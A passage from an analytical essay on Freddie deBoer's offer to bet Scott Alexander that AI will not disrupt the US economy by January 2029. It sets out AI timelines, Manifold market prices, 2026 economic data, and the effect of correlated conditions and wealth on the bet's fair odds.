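Alexander's dates have moved slightly later, though. His 2025 median could still have fallen in the late 2020s. In February 2026 he wrote "early 2030s", and in June he gave AGI an even chance by 2034. He still called 2031 the most likely case, but he also allows for very late dates, which make his median later. The shift is much smaller than deBoer's accusation implies, but it is in the direction deBoer would predict. Alexander now mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's current timelines and prefers Lifland's later dates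 to Kokotajlo's earlier ones. He admits that this is partly out of what he calls cowardice about disagreeing with outside opinion.

The case against the title is stronger. A reader who sees the name *AI 2027* and a month-by-month story will reasonably take 2027 as the forecast, and a 20% estimate given elsewhere won't do much to correct that. DeBoer could fairly say that the group got attention for the fast version and defended the slower one. But the slower forecasts were public from the start, so the complaint is about emphasis.

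The accusation fits other people better. On 11 February 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer wrote that AI would soon do to law, finance, medicine and accounting what it had already done to technology workers. He said the people building the systems expected this in one to five years, and he thought "less" was more likely. Two days later, Suleyman forecast that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Anyone who believed either of them and expected employers to act quickly should have been keen to bet on 2029. If Shumer or Suleyman had answered deBoer by suggesting 2036, deBoer would have had a strong case.

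DeBoer tends to treat people who make large claims about AI as one side with one opinion. In his 2025 essay *The Rage of the AI Guy*, he objects to Alexander's insistence that AI is "not ordinary technology", which is a large claim but has no date attached. Suleyman says 18 months and Alexander says ten years, but this is a disagreement between them and not a motte and bailey, which requires the same person to hold both positions.

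### DeBoer has a safer claim too

A similar objection applies to deBoer's offer, which covers only three years. In his essays, he argues that AI will not remake human life, and he mocks the idea that it might have changed medicine beyond recognition by 2070. Kling noticed the mismatch at once and wrote that deBoer's scepticism seemed "more long-term" than the period he wanted to bet on. An ordinary economy is much easier to predict for 2029 than for 2070, and Alexander's own odds imply that the economy will probably still be ordinary in 2029.

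If deBoer believes the long-term claim, a ten-year bet with sensible limits should appeal to him. He could reasonably decline because his terms have no exception for wars, pandemics or crashes, and ten years leaves far more time for one to happen. He might also not want to wait until 2036 for a result when people are making decisions about AI now. But his excuse would be no better than Alexander's for refusing the 2029 date, which deBoer found unconvincing.

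### Since February

Alexander is at least as convinced as before that AI will overtake people. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (October 2026), he argues that each generation of models has been more intelligent than the last and that at some point they will pass human level. He accepts that progress will eventually level off but sees no good argument that it will do so just before that point. He mentions that an internal OpenAI model had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The letter addresses whether AI will surpass people and doesn't replace the dates he gave in June.

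DeBoer does not seem to have revised his view or withdrawn the offer. On TBPN he again asked AI's promoters for "more showing and less predicting". He said the effects of real AGI would be so profound that nobody would need to argue about it. Alexander's diffusion gap implies that people would still need to argue about it for the first few years, because AGI could exist while most offices were still full of people.

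## Who would be winning, and how likely is each side to win?

DeBoer would be winning. By early December 2026, a little over a quarter of his three years had passed, and the main economic measures were all well within the limits he set. Two estimates from February put his chance of winning at roughly 60%, leaving roughly 40% for Alexander's side.

### The economy since February

| Measure | When deBoer made the offer | Latest figure | DeBoer loses if it is |
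|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.4% | 4.0% (November) | Above 18% |
| Growth in nonfarm productivity | 2.7% in 2025 | 2.1% in the year to the third quarter | Above 8% in any year, or 20% over three |
| Consumer price inflation | 2.4% | 3.7% | Below -2% or above 18%, on average |
| S&P 500 | About 6,850 | About 7,690 (early November) | Below about 2,740 or above about 22,260 |
| Jobs in professional and business services | About 22 million | 22.6 million (October) | Below about 14.5 million |

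Unemployment has moved away from deBoer's limit, though the latest fall is less encouraging than it sounds. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and the rate fell because people left the labour force. The labour force shrank by about 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. Economists interpreted the report very differently. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong" because almost everyone who wants a job already has one.

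People who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so deBoer's separate condition on participation is a useful check. He would lose on it only if the share of people aged 25 to 54 in the labour force dropped from about 84% to below 68%. Roughly 20 million people in that age group would have to leave the labour force, whereas the number of workers of all ages fell by one million in the past year. The participation rate for everyone over 16 was 61.9% in October and had barely changed since January, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

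Economic growth also looks ordinary. The economist Levanon, in *Economic Outlook*, puts it at roughly 2.0–2.5% for 2025. For 2026, private-sector hours worked grew 1.3% in the year to October. Adding productivity growth to that figure gives a rough estimate, which suggests business output rose by a little over 3%. DeBoer's limit for GDP growth works out at about 10.5% a year. The S&P 500 was about 12% above its February level in early November, and it would still be far above the lower limit if it then lost a third of its value.

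Productivity is probably the closest of these measures to its limit, though it isn't very close. It grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the latest quarter it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, against forecasts of 2.8%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). Three years at that faster rate would add up to 11%, a little over half of the 20% deBoer allows. If productivity grows by 2.1% in the first year of the bet, it would have to grow by 8.4% in each of the other two to pass 20%. Growth above 8% in any single year also loses him the bet, so the three-year limit would then hardly matter.

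Employment trends in white-collar industries are mixed. In the year to October, employment grew by 2.5% in consulting and 1.9% in legal services, stayed flat in accounting and fell by 1.1% in computer systems design. It fell further in business support services, which include call centres (3.3%), and in computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting (5.4%). An industry shrinking by 5.4% a year would take more than twelve years to lose half its jobs. These figures are for industries, but deBoer's condition is about occupations. The legal services figure includes law firms' receptionists, for example, and the computer systems design figure leaves out programmers who work at banks.

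Employment in the wider information sector peaked in November 2022 and had fallen 11% by April 2026, according to the Department of Labor (2026). ChatGPT came out in the month of the peak, but AI may not explain all of the decline. The sector also includes telecommunications and film, which were both losing jobs in April, and AI is not the obvious cause in either industry.

The condition that worried people most cannot be checked yet. The May 2026 employer survey of detailed occupations will not come out until spring 2027, so nobody knows how many translators have lost their jobs since February. The official inequality figures for 2026 are due in September 2027.

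### What did forecasters think?

Manifold traders put deBoer's chance of winning on the original terms at 60% on 18 February and 61% on 23 February. Kling also gave him about 60%, but left out the condition on occupations, so his forecast was less favourable to deBoer than the traders' and doesn't clearly make deBoer the favourite. Kling's figure would fall to about 43% if that condition had a 71% chance of holding, as traders later thought, and was independent of the others. It would stay at 60% if the condition failed only when another condition also failed.

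If deBoer has a 61% chance of winning, he would gain $1,100 on average from a bet in which each side stakes $5,000. For the bet to be fair, Alexander would stake about $3,200 against deBoer's $5,000.

Some traders thought 61% was far too low for deBoer. One called the bet an easy win for him and gave each condition, except perhaps the one on occupations, no more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. The automated account that found the limits absurdly wide estimated his chances at 85–90%. Another trader disagreed, leaving an open order to bet against deBoer at 66%, and was willing to bet more.

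Manifold's play money is called mana. The site introduced a real-money version in September 2024 and dropped it in March 2025, according to *Manifold (prediction market)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Manifold's early funding came partly from Alexander's grants programme, and many of its users read his blog, so they may expect faster progress in AI than most people.

Play money also makes prices on distant events less reliable. In April, Manifold traders gave a 92% chance that the Gini coefficient would stay below 0.60, though it was about 0.49 and national income inequality usually moves slowly. A trader certain the condition would hold could earn less than 9% by backing it, and would have to wait almost three years for the payout. Many would rather bet on something that finishes next month. Prices on near-certainties, including several of deBoer's conditions, can therefore stay too low for a long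 time.

Alexander has a related question of his own on Manifold, *By 2028, will there be a visible break in trend line*. It is about whether US GDP, unemployment or productivity will visibly break from its trend by 2028 in a way that most economists attribute directly to AI. The break must be clearly larger than ordinary year-to-year variation, and Alexander will judge what economists think. *Markets by Scott Alexander*, a list on a third-party tracker, showed the price at 42% in June 2026.

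That is close to the 39% chance that traders had given deBoer of losing. The similarity is strange, because a visible break requires much less than 18% unemployment and this question closes sooner. The odds may be close partly because Alexander's question excludes the effects of a bursting AI bubble, which could make deBoer lose the bet.

### Seventeen conditions at once

In April, traders priced fifteen of the 17 conditions between 85% and 92%. The other two were lower, with occupations at 71% and productivity at 78%, and had been at the same level in early March. If 17 independent conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, all of them will hold only 17% of the time. Multiplying the April prices gives about 8%.

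But the conditions tend to hold or fail together, which raises deBoer's chance of winning. His chance can't exceed that of his least likely condition, because he needs all of them to hold. The April prices therefore put his chance somewhere between 8%, if the conditions are unrelated, and 71%, if they are linked as tightly as possible.

The February price of 61% is near the top of that range and implies that deBoer had a 39% chance of losing. The April prices imply a 29% chance that an occupation would lose half its jobs, which would be enough for him to lose. If we combine the two, this would happen in about three-quarters of his losses, whether or not other conditions also failed.

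The prices imply separate chances of failure for the 17 conditions, which add up to an average of 2.3 failures. If there is only a 39% chance that anything fails at all, an average of about six conditions must fail when deBoer loses. That would mean the economy either stays normal or changes drastically, with little in between, which fits badly with the fear that one small occupation could lose him the bet while everything else carried on as usual. More likely, traders exaggerated the risk to most of the safer conditions, for the same reason that applies to the Gini coefficient. DeBoer's real chance of winning could then be well above 61%, particularly if "occupational category" means one of the 23 major groups.

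The calm since February should also help deBoer a little. Getting through the first nine or ten months would raise his chance of winning to about 70% if the 39% risk had been spread evenly over the three years. But few people who expected an upheaval expected it in 2026, so most of the risk is still ahead and the actual gain is smaller.

### AI got much better and the economy stayed normal

In February 2026, Kling was struck by students using OpenClaw, an AI agent "which did not exist a few weeks ago", and expected them to far outperform today's workforce. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, when US unemployment was 4.2%. By October, unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over was only 2.6%, and professional and business services had added 70,000 jobs in a month.

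DeBoer can fairly cite this as support for his argument that impressive demonstrations are a poor guide to what happens in the economy, since the two differed sharply over the past year. The figures are stronger evidence against Suleyman's forecast, which sets a deadline between February and August 2027 for automating most white-collar tasks.

Ordinary economic figures for 2026 are much less of a problem for Alexander than for someone who expects rapid adoption, because he expects a long delay between AI becoming capable and its widespread use. Both men should have expected an ordinary 2026, so it does little to settle their argument.

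AI's effects may also come late and then arrive quickly. Levanon argues that actual GDP has fallen unusually far behind and is now catching up, as spending on AI infrastructure adds to demand now and to capacity later. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists signs that AI is transforming an economy, and notes that some kinds of capital may multiply well before automation is extensive enough to raise output much. During those years, companies would be building data centres with little effect on measured productivity. The lab's signs include a rising share of income going to the owners of capital, which none of deBoer's conditions measures directly. The shift could be under way for some time before it broke any of his limits.

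AI's effect on the economy would have to speed up a great deal for deBoer to lose, though. To go from 4.0% to 18% by January 2029, unemployment would have to rise by more than half a percentage point every month, over twice its pace in the 2007–09 recession. Productivity growth would have to roughly quadruple. Either is possible if AI becomes able to do most office work in 2027 and employers adopt it at once, but adoption has barely begun.

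Economists' forecasts don't narrow the odds much. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over a decade, which range from 0.1% to 30%. An extra 0.1% would be too small to notice in the GDP figures, while an extra 30% would push GDP past deBoer's limit about 13 months after the boom began.

In May 2025 the forecaster David Manheim bet Vasco Grilo that US unemployment would average more than 8% in 2027, as Grilo describes in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (2025). If it does, Grilo will donate $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice, and otherwise Manheim will donate $1,000 to one of Grilo's. At those odds Manheim needs a one-in-three chance of winning to break even. He argued that AI companies were holding up a stalled economy. If they kept succeeding, they would probably displace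 workers, and if they failed, the market would crash.

So far the companies have kept investing and unemployment has stayed low, which is the outcome his argument least allows for. Thomas Kwa gave a plausible reason in a reply to Grilo's post. AI would push unemployment above 8% only if it replaced people faster than they could find other work, even during the boom it had created. But Kwa was talking about 2027, and added that "2029 could be a different story".

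### What would $5,000 be worth to the winner?

A break-even probability of 50% assumes that a dollar is worth the same to Alexander whether he wins or loses. If AI makes shareholders rich, a dollar will be worth less to him. Suppose he had $200,000 in savings, all in an index fund. If the S&P 500 rose just past deBoer's upper limit, Alexander would have $650,000, and another $5,000 would add less than 1%.

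Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice as much money. Each dollar Alexander won in the boom would then be worth about 31 cents to him, while each dollar he lost in a normal economy would be worth a full dollar. He would need to be about 76% sure of winning for equal stakes to make sense. If deBoer owned shares, he would be in the opposite position, because he would have to pay only in a boom, when he could easily afford it.

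Alexander could also profit more from being right by investing in an index fund. In the same boom, $5,000 would gain more than $11,000, over twice what deBoer was offering. In an ordinary market, he would probably keep most of the $5,000 or make a modest profit. Kwa declined a large bet with Grilo on energy use for a similar reason, saying that the markets would probably offer better odds on something so unlikely.

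The value of the $5,000 to Alexander depends on which of deBoer's limits is broken. The money would be worth more to him if he won because of a crash or mass unemployment, since his investments and his readers' willingness to pay for newsletters might then have collapsed. Manheim said of his own bet, "if I'm right the money is worth more to me".

The $300,000 growth bet agreed in August deals with some of these problems. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, all payments rise with consumer prices, and the optimists collect as soon as an official release shows fast enough growth. If MacAskill wins, his $40,000 goes to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks, so its value doesn't depend on how rich he is by then. DeBoer's offer doesn't adjust for inflation. If prices rose by 18% a year, the most his terms allow, he could win $5,000 that would buy only about as much as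 $3,000 does now.
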